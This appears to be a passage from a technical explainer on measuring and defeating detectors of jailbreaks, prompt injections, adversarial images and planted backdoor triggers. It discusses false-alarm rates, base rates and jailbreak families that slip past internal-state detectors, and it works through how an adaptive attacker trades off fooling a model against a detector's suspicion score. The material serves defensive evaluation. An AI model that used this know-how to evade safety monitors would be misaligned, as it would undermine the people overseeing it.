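To fix the false-alarm rate, a tester calibrates the detector by running it on genuine inputs and setting the threshold so that the permitted share of them score above it. With 1,000 genuine inputs and a limit of 1%, ten would score above the threshold. Calibration makes it possible to compare detectors with different scoring scales, but the result still depends on the test set. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen detectors of malicious instructions at a 1% false-alarm rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark. Liu also set each threshold using the same genuine inputs on which he measured false alarms. This favours the detectors, because an operator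 has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives.

### When attacks are rare

Whether a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5% is low enough in practice depends on the base rate, the share of incoming inputs that are attacks. Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 95%.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
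| Attacks flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Genuine inputs flagged | 49,950 | 999 |
| All alarms | 50,900 | 1,949 |
| Share of alarms that are real (precision) | 1.9% | 49% |

If a reviewer needs one minute for each alarm, the 5% setting creates about 848 hours of work and the 0.1% setting about 32. Catching more attacks barely changes the precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 would still have a precision of only 2% at the 5% setting, because genuine inputs outnumber attacks 999 to 1. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

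precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When attacks are rare, about half of the alarms are real if the false-alarm rate equals the base rate multiplied by the detection rate. In this example that is 0.1% × 95% = 0.095%, or just under one false alarm per 1,000 genuine inputs.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is an early statement of this problem for computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of interpreting an alarm without considering how rare real attacks are. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

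Axelsson then considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% at that false-alarm rate, the share would fall to 58%. Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get. He also knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations and steel mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false.

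Axelsson calls the share of alarms that are real the "Bayesian detection rate". This is another name for precision, and it is easy to confuse with the ordinary detection rate. In the example with one million inputs, the detector catches 95% of the attacks at the 5% setting, but its Bayesian detection rate is 1.9%.

A balanced test set, with equal numbers of attacks and genuine inputs, hides how many false alarms a detector would raise when most inputs are genuine. Suppose a tester tries the same two settings on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 genuine inputs. The 5% setting produces 950 real alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 95%. The 0.1% setting raises precision to 99.9% and accuracy from 95% to about 97.5%. These gains look modest, even though the same change would eliminate almost 49,000 false alarms among the million inputs.

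The marketplace test was less extreme, with one attack for every nine genuine photographs, and the detector's precision was 90%. If only one photograph in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector with the same threshold would have a precision of about 8%. Shire and Kim (2026) made this calculation for a real detector of malicious instructions in *PIDS-Bench*. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, was above 0.98 on their main test. Its precision would be 89.3% if one input in ten were an attack, 43.1% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. They describe one in 1,000 as realistic, but did not measure how common attacks are in actual use.

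A detector with low precision can still be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort. An identity service could ask everyone it flags to take a second photograph. Suppose this second check also has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. It would flag about 3,400 of the 50,900 flagged inputs again, and 27% of those would be real attacks. The errors are probably not independent, though, because bad lighting could cause both checks to fail.

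### Genuine inputs that resemble attacks

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which genuine inputs it is tested on, because some resemble attacks more than others. Shire and Kim found that their best detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. One of their simpler detectors gave a high suspicion score even to a request for help writing instructions that would resist an attack. They caution that such prompts are a stress test, and that the results do not predict the false-alarm rate in normal use.

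Moving the threshold did not solve the problem of false alarms on difficult harmless prompts. The researchers tried every threshold on three detectors, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. The best detector scored about a third of them above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to accept them would also have let many attacks through. Adding 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data reduced false alarms on similar curated prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on prompts from public collections hardly changed, going from 31.4% to 31%.

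*BELLS-O* (2026) reports an even more extreme result, in which Lakera Guard, a specialised detector, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because it labels requests by intent, but they would be correct for an operator who might want to block requests phrased this way. Some attackers deliberately cause false alarms, and for web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks online, a single false alarm may end the user's task.

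### Averages and the attacker's choice

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks in each of five families and 10% in a sixth. If the test gives every family equal weight, the average detection rate is (5 × 99% + 10%) ÷ 6 ≈ 84%. An attacker who can choose the sixth family faces a detection rate of 10%.

The average also depends on how many examples of each family the tester collected. If the sixth family supplied only 20 of 2,000 test attacks, the overall rate would be 98.1%. Neither 84% nor 98.1% predicts the detection rate in use unless attackers use the families in the same proportions as the test. An average with realistic proportions would be useful if attackers did not know about the detector or could not change their methods. This is the fixed population of attacks that Gilmer and colleagues described. But if half of all attackers later switched to the sixth family and the rest split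 evenly among the other five, the detection rate would fall to 54.5%, even though the detector had not changed.

Carlini and colleagues make the same point about averages from the attacker's side. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first always succeeds against a known 0.1% of users and succeeds 50% of the time against everyone else. The second succeeds 50.05% of the time against any user. Both have the same average success rate, but only the first is a serious threat, because it reliably exposes a few people.

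Reporting the lowest rate for any family solves part of this problem, but that figure can be unreliable when families are small. If a detector caught 14 of 19 attacks in one family, its true detection rate for that family could plausibly be from about 49% to 91%. With many such families, at least one is likely to have a low rate by chance. Reporting every family's rate with the number of attacks tested is better.

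### Sampling error

Even a perfect test score leaves some uncertainty about a detector's true miss rate. A detector that misses 3% of attacks would still catch all 100 in a test about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so a perfect score on 100 attacks cannot rule out a miss rate near 3%. When a detector misses nothing in n independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from zero to about 3 ÷ n. To show that it misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

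Measuring false-alarm rates also requires large tests, because acceptable rates are so low. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms on 1,000 genuine inputs, but that result would also be compatible with a rate of nearly 0.3%. At that higher rate, the service with one million inputs would get about 3,000 false alarms, and the detector's precision would be 24% rather than 49%.

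These calculations assume independent trials. A hundred versions of one attack that differ by a few characters are closer to one trial than to a hundred, since a detector that misses one of them will probably miss the others.

Researchers often estimate sampling error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets at random from the original one, with replacement, and checking how much the result varies. Shire and Kim drew 10,000 such sets and obtained an interval of 28.8% to 34.2% around their 31.4% false-alarm rate. The interval is narrow, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test.

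A confidence interval for the detection rate does not cover attacks that somebody chooses after seeing the detector, because the calculation treats future attacks as random draws from the population that supplied the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of that population. An attacker who can keep trying until one attack gets through can then resend that input and succeed every time, as long as the detector does not change. Testing more random attacks would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not make this strategy less effective. The attacker may also invent a method that was not in the population.

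### Jailbreak detectors on real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied how thresholds, realistic traffic and differences between attack families affect jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal calculations:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
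- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect analyses hidden states, the intermediate values that the model computes.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained on hidden states from MTK's reference prompts.

The study used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is, as a baseline. It ran all five methods on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks came from twelve published jailbreak families. The study tests only non-adaptive attackers, who submit known jailbreak prompts, have no access to the detector and do not try to optimise against it.

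The harmless prompts came mainly from Dolly, which contains curated instructions, and from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real users. The researchers first calibrated each detector on 200 Dolly prompts to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, then ran it on ToxicChat. MTK's false-alarm rate there was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. GradSafe, the linear probe and perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model exceeded 5%.

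With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could have pushed the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK's false-alarm rate was lower when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the size of the Dolly sample does not explain the high rates. MTK gave Dolly prompts lower suspicion scores than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low for real traffic. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

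Calibrating on ToxicChat brought the false-alarm rate close to 5% but reduced detection. The linear probe's average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%, and GradSafe's on Mistral fell from 75.4% to 35%. Almost no attacks from some families were detected. The table gives MTK's AUROC, followed by its detection rate at the 5% false-alarm target, for five of the twelve families. SAA adds a chosen suffix to a harmful request, Zulu translates the request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, DrAttack breaks the request into parts, and PAIR uses another language model to refine the prompt.

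| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942; 11.4% | 0.918; 0.2% | 0.981; 100% | 0.850; 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902; 3.4% | 0.975; 75.2% | 0.958; 68.8% | 0.866; 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969; 93.6% | 0.984; 95.6% | 0.925; 10.8% | 0.961; 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922; 58.4% | 0.960; 86.2% | 0.928; 12.4% | 0.957; 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936; 76.8% | 0.956; 82.8% | 0.977; 90.6% | 0.939; 72.6% |
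| Mean of all twelve | 0.935; 57.0% | 0.962; 74.2% | 0.943; 60.8% | 0.912; 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 but missed nearly every SAA prompt. Other detectors had similar gaps. The four internal detectors and four models make 16 pairs, and in 11 of them at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With SAA excluded, this happened in nine pairs, and Zulu was among the missed families in eight of them.

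A small change in the threshold could greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because nearly all the SAA prompts had scores between the thresholds that gave those two false-alarm rates.

The original SAA prompts all made the same underlying request, so 500 of them were far from independent trials. The researchers therefore combined the SAA format with 850 different harmful requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. When the researchers removed the suffix, detection rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, but only to 6.7% on Vicuna.

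With false alarms limited to 1%, which the researchers consider closer to what a deployed system needs, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK caught 17.4% on Llama-3. The internal detectors caught almost no SAA prompts, and the best result was GradSafe's 9.8% on Vicuna. Perplexity caught every SAA prompt on the other three models, probably because the suffixes are improbable text, but it averaged at most 17.1% across the twelve attack families. A system could use perplexity alongside an internal detector, but their combined false alarms would have to stay within the same limit.

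Part of the variation came from MTK's reference prompts. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which set of them was drawn. The researchers also tried replacing 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

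Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and, for every model except Llama-2, GradSafe. Their bootstrap intervals do not account for unseen kinds of jailbreak. Their detection rates count all attack prompts, including those that would not have produced a harmful answer. They checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful and found that only three contained harmful information that somebody could act on.

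## How detectors recognise altered inputs

A detector needs a measurement that differs between genuine and altered inputs. Researchers proposed many of the basic measurements for images in 2017 and 2018 and tested them mainly on small pixel changes. Each detector relies on an assumption about how an alteration affects the model. An attack that violates this assumption can evade the detector even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

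### Low confidence and energy

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest suspicion score is 1 minus the largest probability. An image labelled "cat" with 98% probability scores 0.02, and one labelled "cat" with 55% probability scores 0.45. Using this score assumes that altered inputs leave the classifier less certain.

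Energy is a related score computed directly from the logits. For logits a, b and so on, it is −ln(eᵃ + eᵇ + …). A higher energy is more suspicious, on the assumption that genuine inputs produce larger logits. Energy can distinguish inputs with the same confidence score. For example, logits of (6, 2) and (2, −2) both give the first class a probability of 98.2%, but their energies are about −6.02 and −2.02.

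Confidence fails as a signal when the attacker keeps altering the image until the classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong answer. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 92% on genuine photographs and about 98% on images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. A detector that flags low-confidence images would tend to flag the genuine photographs first. It would do better against JSMA, an attack that changes a limited number of pixels, because average confidence on those images was only 40% to 43%. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) use confidence and energy as baselines but warn that both may miss confident errors.

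### Distance from typical activations

When a neural network processes an image, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's activations are from those of the training images. They first compute the average activations μ_c for each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary around these averages and how they vary together. For a new image x with activations f(x), the score is

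M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Taking the maximum selects the nearest class. M is a confidence score, so a detector flags images with a low M.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the nearest class has its average at (0, 0), and the activations vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. An image at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 4² ÷ 4 = 4. An image at (0, 3) has a squared distance of 3² ÷ 1 = 9. The second image is closer to the average in ordinary distance but more suspicious, because genuine images are rarely that far from the average in that direction.

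The method assumes that the activations of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. As evidence, Lee and colleagues showed that assigning each image to the class with the nearest cloud was about as accurate as using the original network. They also combined the scores from several layers, using example attacks to set each layer's weight. When 5% of genuine CIFAR-10 images were wrongly flagged, the combined detector caught 95.8% of images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. Lee and colleagues call the 95.8% a true negative rate because they treat genuine images as the positive class.

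A detector that uses this formula will accept an altered photograph of a dog if its activations fall in the middle of the "cat" cluster, because its distance from the nearest class is then small.

### Comparing answers before and after simplification

Feature squeezing relies on the fact that images contain more detail than a classifier needs. Xu and colleagues run the classifier on an image and on a simplified copy, then add up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

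score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities for the original image, and q₁, q₂ and so on are those for the copy. The score ranges from 0 to 2. It reaches 2 if the classifier is certain of one class for the original and of another for the copy.

A detector can simplify an image by using fewer brightness levels. To keep i bits per pixel, it multiplies each brightness by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes either 0 or 1.

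Suppose the four-pixel classifier described earlier, with weights (2, −3, 1, −2) and constant 1.4, converts a total t into a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵗ) that the digit is a 7. A genuine 7 that is almost black and white has the brightnesses (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). An attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 and submits (0.8, 1.0, 0.1, 0.2). One-bit squeezing turns both images into (1, 1, 0, 0). Another attacker changes only the first pixel of the genuine image, from 0.9 to 0.4, and squeezing turns the result into (0, 1, 0, 0).

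| Image | Total | Probability of "7" | Probability of "7" after squeezing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine 7 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.02 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.047 | 0.982 | 1.87 |
| First pixel changed by 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.01 |

Feature squeezing relies on simplification removing the alteration while preserving the genuine content. Rounding undoes the four small changes in the first attack but enlarges the single large change in the second, so the classifier outputs "3" for the second attack both before and after rounding. A threshold of 1 therefore catches the first attack and misses the second.

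Median smoothing is better suited to isolated changes because it replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that a detector should combine several kinds of squeezing. Xu and colleagues do this by taking the highest of the individual scores. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes a simpler variant, which flags an image whenever squeezing changes its predicted class.

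Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only genuine images, aiming for a false-alarm rate below 5%. The best combinations caught 98.2% of successful attacks on handwritten digits from MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The false-alarm rates on separate images were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. The detection rates are averages, and the rates for individual attacks varied widely. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of images from every version of the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 20.8% from the older and cruder fast gradient sign method.

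The researchers suspect that the older attack is harder to detect because it makes larger changes. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) likewise argues that squeezing works well against the newer attacks because they change the image as little as possible. An attack that people are less likely to notice may therefore be easier for this detector to catch.

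### Reconstruction error

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The method relies on the assumption that an autoencoder trained on genuine images will rebuild them accurately and altered images poorly. One possible score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the image and the rebuilt copy. MagNet can also compare the classifier's outputs for the two images, as feature squeezing does.

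Small changes can be hard to distinguish from the autoencoder's ordinary errors. Suppose its average squared error on a genuine photograph is 0.005. If an attacker moves every pixel by 8/255 and the autoencoder removes the change completely, the error rises by only about (8/255)² = 0.001. When the error varies by more than this among genuine photographs, no threshold can separate genuine from altered photographs well. Handwritten digits are easier to reconstruct accurately, so the same change would be easier to detect.

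Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false-alarm rates. On MNIST, with 0.4% false alarms, MagNet detected 91.8% of all attacks and feature squeezing detected 69.1%. On CIFAR-10, with 1.28% false alarms, MagNet detected 50.4% and feature squeezing 60.9%. This comparison included failed attacks and used stricter thresholds, so feature squeezing's detection rates are lower here than in its main results.

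### A trained detector

A developer can also train a detector on examples of genuine and altered inputs. One early design attached a small network to a middle layer of the classifier and left the classifier unchanged. Another added an "adversarial" class to the classifier, which reduced its accuracy on genuine images. In both designs, the score is the network's estimated probability that the input is altered.

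Such a detector relies on future inputs resembling its training examples. PIP, a detector from 2024, asks a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) an irrelevant question about each image, then trains a classifier on the model's attention maps, which record the parts of the input that the model draws on. According to *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), PIP caught 94% to 100% of altered images in a general collection when trained on examples from that collection, but only 28% to 48% when trained on medical images.

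### A second model

A second model can check the first one's answer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far score each image as 1 minus the probability that the second model gives to the first model's answer. If the first model classifies an image as a "3" and the second gives "3" a probability of 5%, the score is 0.95. An image is flagged if its score exceeds the threshold for its class, which is set so that about 5% of genuine images exceed it. MirrorCheck, a detector for vision-language models, gives the model's caption to an image generator and compares the result with the input image. If the model describes an altered photograph of a dog as a bus, the generated image will show a bus and won't match the photograph.

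Both designs assume that the check will not repeat the first model's mistake. This is doubtful when the two models are similar, since researchers have known since 2013 that images altered to fool one network can also fool others. MirrorCheck could also raise a false alarm on a genuine photograph if an accurate but vague caption, such as "an animal outdoors", produces a drawing that looks nothing like the photograph.

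### Which early designs remain in use as baselines

Researchers now use Mahalanobis detection, feature squeezing and MagNet mostly for comparison with newer methods. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares all three with a new detector that rounds pixel values to prime numbers according to a secret key, then checks whether the image has similar neighbours in the rounded data and in the network's activations. The table gives the combined accuracy on genuine and altered images for seven of the thirteen attacks tested.

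| Attack | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Kaul and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 73.8% | 60.9% | 44.7% | 98.0% |
| Projected gradient descent (repeated small gradient steps) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 97.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.6% | 86.0% | 56.7% | 97.0% |
| Square (uses only the model's answers) | 89.2% | 88.5% | 44.4% | 97.6% |
| Patch | 86.4% | 67.8% | 57.3% | 98.0% |
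| Pixel flip | 51.7% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 97.0% |
| Rotation | 50.3% | 52.7% | 49.1% | 95.9% |

Guessing would score 50% on a balanced test, so none of the older detectors was much use against pixel flips or rotation. Feature squeezing again did better against Carlini–Wagner than against the fast gradient sign method. The older methods' results deserve some caution because they come from researchers proposing a competing detector.

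Changing the model can affect detection as much as changing the attack. When Kaul and colleagues switched from a convolutional network to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, the Mahalanobis detector's F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.67 on all six attacks tested. A detector that flagged every image in a balanced test would score 0.67.

### Sparse autoencoders in vision-language models

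*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* introduces SAEgis, a detector that looks for activation patterns typical of altered images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. The researchers trained theirs on 500,000 ordinary samples, with 32,768 features and at most 64 active at a time. They put it inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model.

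The researchers then chose the 256 features whose average value increased most from 800 genuine images to 100 altered ones. The model processes an image as a series of tokens, each representing a small piece of it. A feature's value for an image is its strongest activation multiplied by ln(1 + the number of tokens in which it is active).

The suspicion score is the average number of these 256 features that are active per token. For example, an image whose four tokens had 3, 5, 4 and 8 of these features active would score 5. The researchers set the threshold so that 2% of a separate set of 100 genuine images scored above it. They also tested a version that averages the scores from three layers.

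The researchers could distinguish altered images from genuine ones by which features became active, but not by plain reconstruction error. The autoencoder rebuilt the activations of both kinds of image with almost equal accuracy.

Each test used 100 genuine and 100 altered images. The three attacks were SSA-CWA, which is older and weaker, and the newer M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table compares detectors on one set of general images altered by FOA-Attack, and only the examples used to set up the detectors vary. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, which can be calculated from the published precision. The "average activations" detector compares an image's activations with the averages for genuine and altered images.

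| Detector | Examples of the same images and attack | Examples of an older attack | Examples from medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 100%; 1% | 98%; 0% | 100%; 22% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 95%; 1% | 37%; 3% | 98%; 5% |
| Average activations, three layers | 100%; 2% | 100%; 1% | 100%; 78% |
| Average activations, one layer | 85%; 0% | 3%; 0% | 100%; 97% |
| PIP | 85%; 2% | 64%; 2% | 67%; 2% |

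An unfamiliar attack mainly reduced detection, especially for detectors that used a single layer. SAEgis caught 37% of altered inputs when it used the layer that passes visual information to the language model, but 90% when it used the first layer of the vision component. The researchers suggest this is because fine textures and edges differ less between attacks than the overall effects that appear deeper in the model.

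Unfamiliar images mainly caused false alarms, although they made PIP miss more attacks. Three-layer SAEgis flagged 22 of 100 genuine images, against a target of 2%, because its threshold was set on medical images and the general images activated more of the chosen features. An operator could reset the threshold using local genuine images, but this might lower the detection rate. Across all tests on unfamiliar images, three-layer SAEgis had an average detection rate of 96.2% and a precision of 93.1%. The three-layer average-activations detector caught 99.9% of attacks, but its precision was 71.4%.

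The results for unfamiliar attacks are less impressive than they look. The researchers trained every detector on SSA-CWA and tested it on one of two newer attacks, which activate nearly the same features in SAEgis as each other. With three layers, the simpler average-activations detector handled this change as well as SAEgis did. The researchers also chose SAEgis's layers after testing them on one of the image-and-attack combinations in the main results. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

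### Planted triggers

A planted trigger works only because someone tampered with the model's training, so its detector looks for signs that the model is responding to the trigger rather than the rest of the image. STRIP (2019) blends the image with several others and checks whether the model's output stays the same. The output usually changes for a genuine image, but a strong trigger can keep it the same in every blend. The method fails when the trigger is too weak to do this.

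Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) developed TED-LaST from an earlier detector called TED. At each layer of the network, TED-LaST ranks a set of genuine reference images by how similar their activations are to those of the image being checked. It then records the rank of the most similar reference image from the class the model predicted. A genuine image of a truck might have ranks of 1, 2, 1 and 1 over four layers. An image of a cat with a trigger that makes the model answer "truck" might have ranks of 40, 25, 6 and 1, because the early layers still process it as a cat.

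TED-LaST gives more weight to layers that separate the classes clearly. It compares an input's weighted ranks with those of genuine images in the predicted class, and sets a threshold for each class that rejects 5% of the genuine images. Setting it up requires correctly labelled genuine images (200 per class in the main tests) and access to the network's layers, but no examples of the trigger. It assumes that the network's early layers represent a triggered image differently from images of its target class.

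Mo and colleagues tested a plain trigger (a small square in the corner of the image) and two harder attacks. Adap-Blend covers the image with a faint pattern, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. In both, the attacker trains the model on only part of the trigger and includes some triggered images with their correct labels. This stops the model from forming an unusually strong link between the trigger and one class. The detection rates below are for CIFAR-10 and can be calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

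| Detector | Plain trigger | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 99% | 4% | 1% |
| TED | 91% | 57% | 70% |
| TED-LaST | 99% | 93% | 91% |

STRIP flagged about 5% of genuine images in the Adap-Blend test, so it was slightly more likely to flag a genuine image than a triggered one. TED-LaST flagged about 6% of genuine images in that test and 5% in the Adap-Patch test, close to its target false-alarm rate. Its lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was about 80%, against a trigger that the attacker trained in parts and whose effect depended on its strength and the image's original class.

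Mo and colleagues designed TED-LaST with these training tricks in mind, whereas STRIP was not designed for the harder triggers. They call the attacks adaptive because the triggered images are harder to separate from genuine ones, but the attacker did not optimise the images against TED-LaST's own score.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response is to reject the flagged input. This stops every attack that the detector catches, but it also denies service to people whose inputs are flagged by mistake. A physical system that rejects an input needs something safe to do instead. Xu and colleagues suggest that an autonomous drone could return to its base. Each false alarm would then end a flight early.

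A system can instead purify the input, meaning it tries to remove the alteration and then answers as usual. It can do this by using the simplified copy that feature squeezing produces. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing raised the classifier's accuracy on attacks from 2.3% to 77.3% but lowered its accuracy on genuine photographs from 94.8% to 89.3%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 68.1% on attacks and fell from 69.7% to 65.4% on genuine photographs. The classifier therefore still gets many attacks wrong after purification, and nobody is warned unless the system also reports that it flagged the input.

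Purifying only the flagged images limits the damage to genuine ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the model's answers stay the same for 95% of genuine images. But feature squeezing flags the genuine images for which the model's answer changes most after simplification. For these images, purification will often replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Asking a person works well for small pixel changes, since a reviewer can still see the panda. It can also work for a planted trigger, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise the trigger can still see that "speed limit" is the wrong answer for a stop sign. Human review adds delay and labour, and the labour depends on the actual false-alarm rate rather than the target. If a service receives 10,000 genuine photographs a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each flag, a 2% false-alarm rate creates less than two hours of work a day, while the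 22% that SAEgis reached on unfamiliar images would create more than 18.

An online service can also respond to the sender rather than the single input. Xu and colleagues point out that attackers may fail many times before they succeed, and that an operator who notices the failed attempts can block the sender. Their CIFAR-10 detector flagged 22.2% of failed attacks and 4.9% of genuine images. At those rates, 50 failed attacks would produce about 11 flags, and 50 genuine images would produce two or three. The 22.2% figure is very uncertain, because only 27 of the 1,100 attacks failed and the researchers used just half of the images to measure detection. Blocking a genuine sender is also a more serious mistake than rejecting one genuine image.

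## Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker tries to alter an input so that the model gives a wrong answer and the detector gives a low suspicion score. In most tests of image detectors, the attacker tries only to make the model give a wrong answer. The detection rate from such a test can be far higher than the rate the same detector would achieve against someone who knows how it works.

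### Combining two aims

The attacker can combine both aims in one quantity and change the input step by step to increase it:

objective = probability of the wrong answer − λ × suspicion score

The changes must stay within a limit, such as 8/255 per pixel. The weight λ sets how much of the first aim the attacker will give up for the second. Suppose an attacker is choosing among three versions of a photograph, and the detector flags any image that scores above 0.5.

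| Version | Probability of the wrong answer | Suspicion score | Objective, λ = 0 | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.49 |
| Strongly altered | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | −8.01 |
| Altered and camouflaged | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.20 |

With λ = 0, the attacker ignores the detector and submits the strongly altered version, which the detector catches. With λ = 1, the attacker submits the camouflaged version, which has the highest objective value and gets past the detector. With λ = 10, the attacker gives so much weight to avoiding suspicion that it leaves the photograph unaltered. A tester who tried only λ = 10 would report that no attack succeeded, even though the camouflaged version would have.

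An attack can also fail because the gradient gives it no direction. If a detector rounds every pixel to black or white, changing a pixel's brightness from 0.90 to 0.89 does not change the rounded image, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacker can often get around it by calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding. Vashagh and Razavi-Far warn that a defence can look robust merely because the attack could not optimise through it. They recommend attacking each detector directly, checking that every altered image stays within the size limit, and reporting how often the attack fools the classifier.

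Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors in their 2017 study. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen more recent defences, not all of them detectors, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers of those defences had tried their own adaptive attacks, but these were too weak.

### Attacking each detector through its own score

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested four standard detectors and their own second-model detector, which they call a verifier, on three image collections: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). For each test, they altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly and collected 1,000 that fooled it into giving a chosen wrong answer, 100 for each possible answer. In each attack, they also tried to lower the score of the detector being tested.

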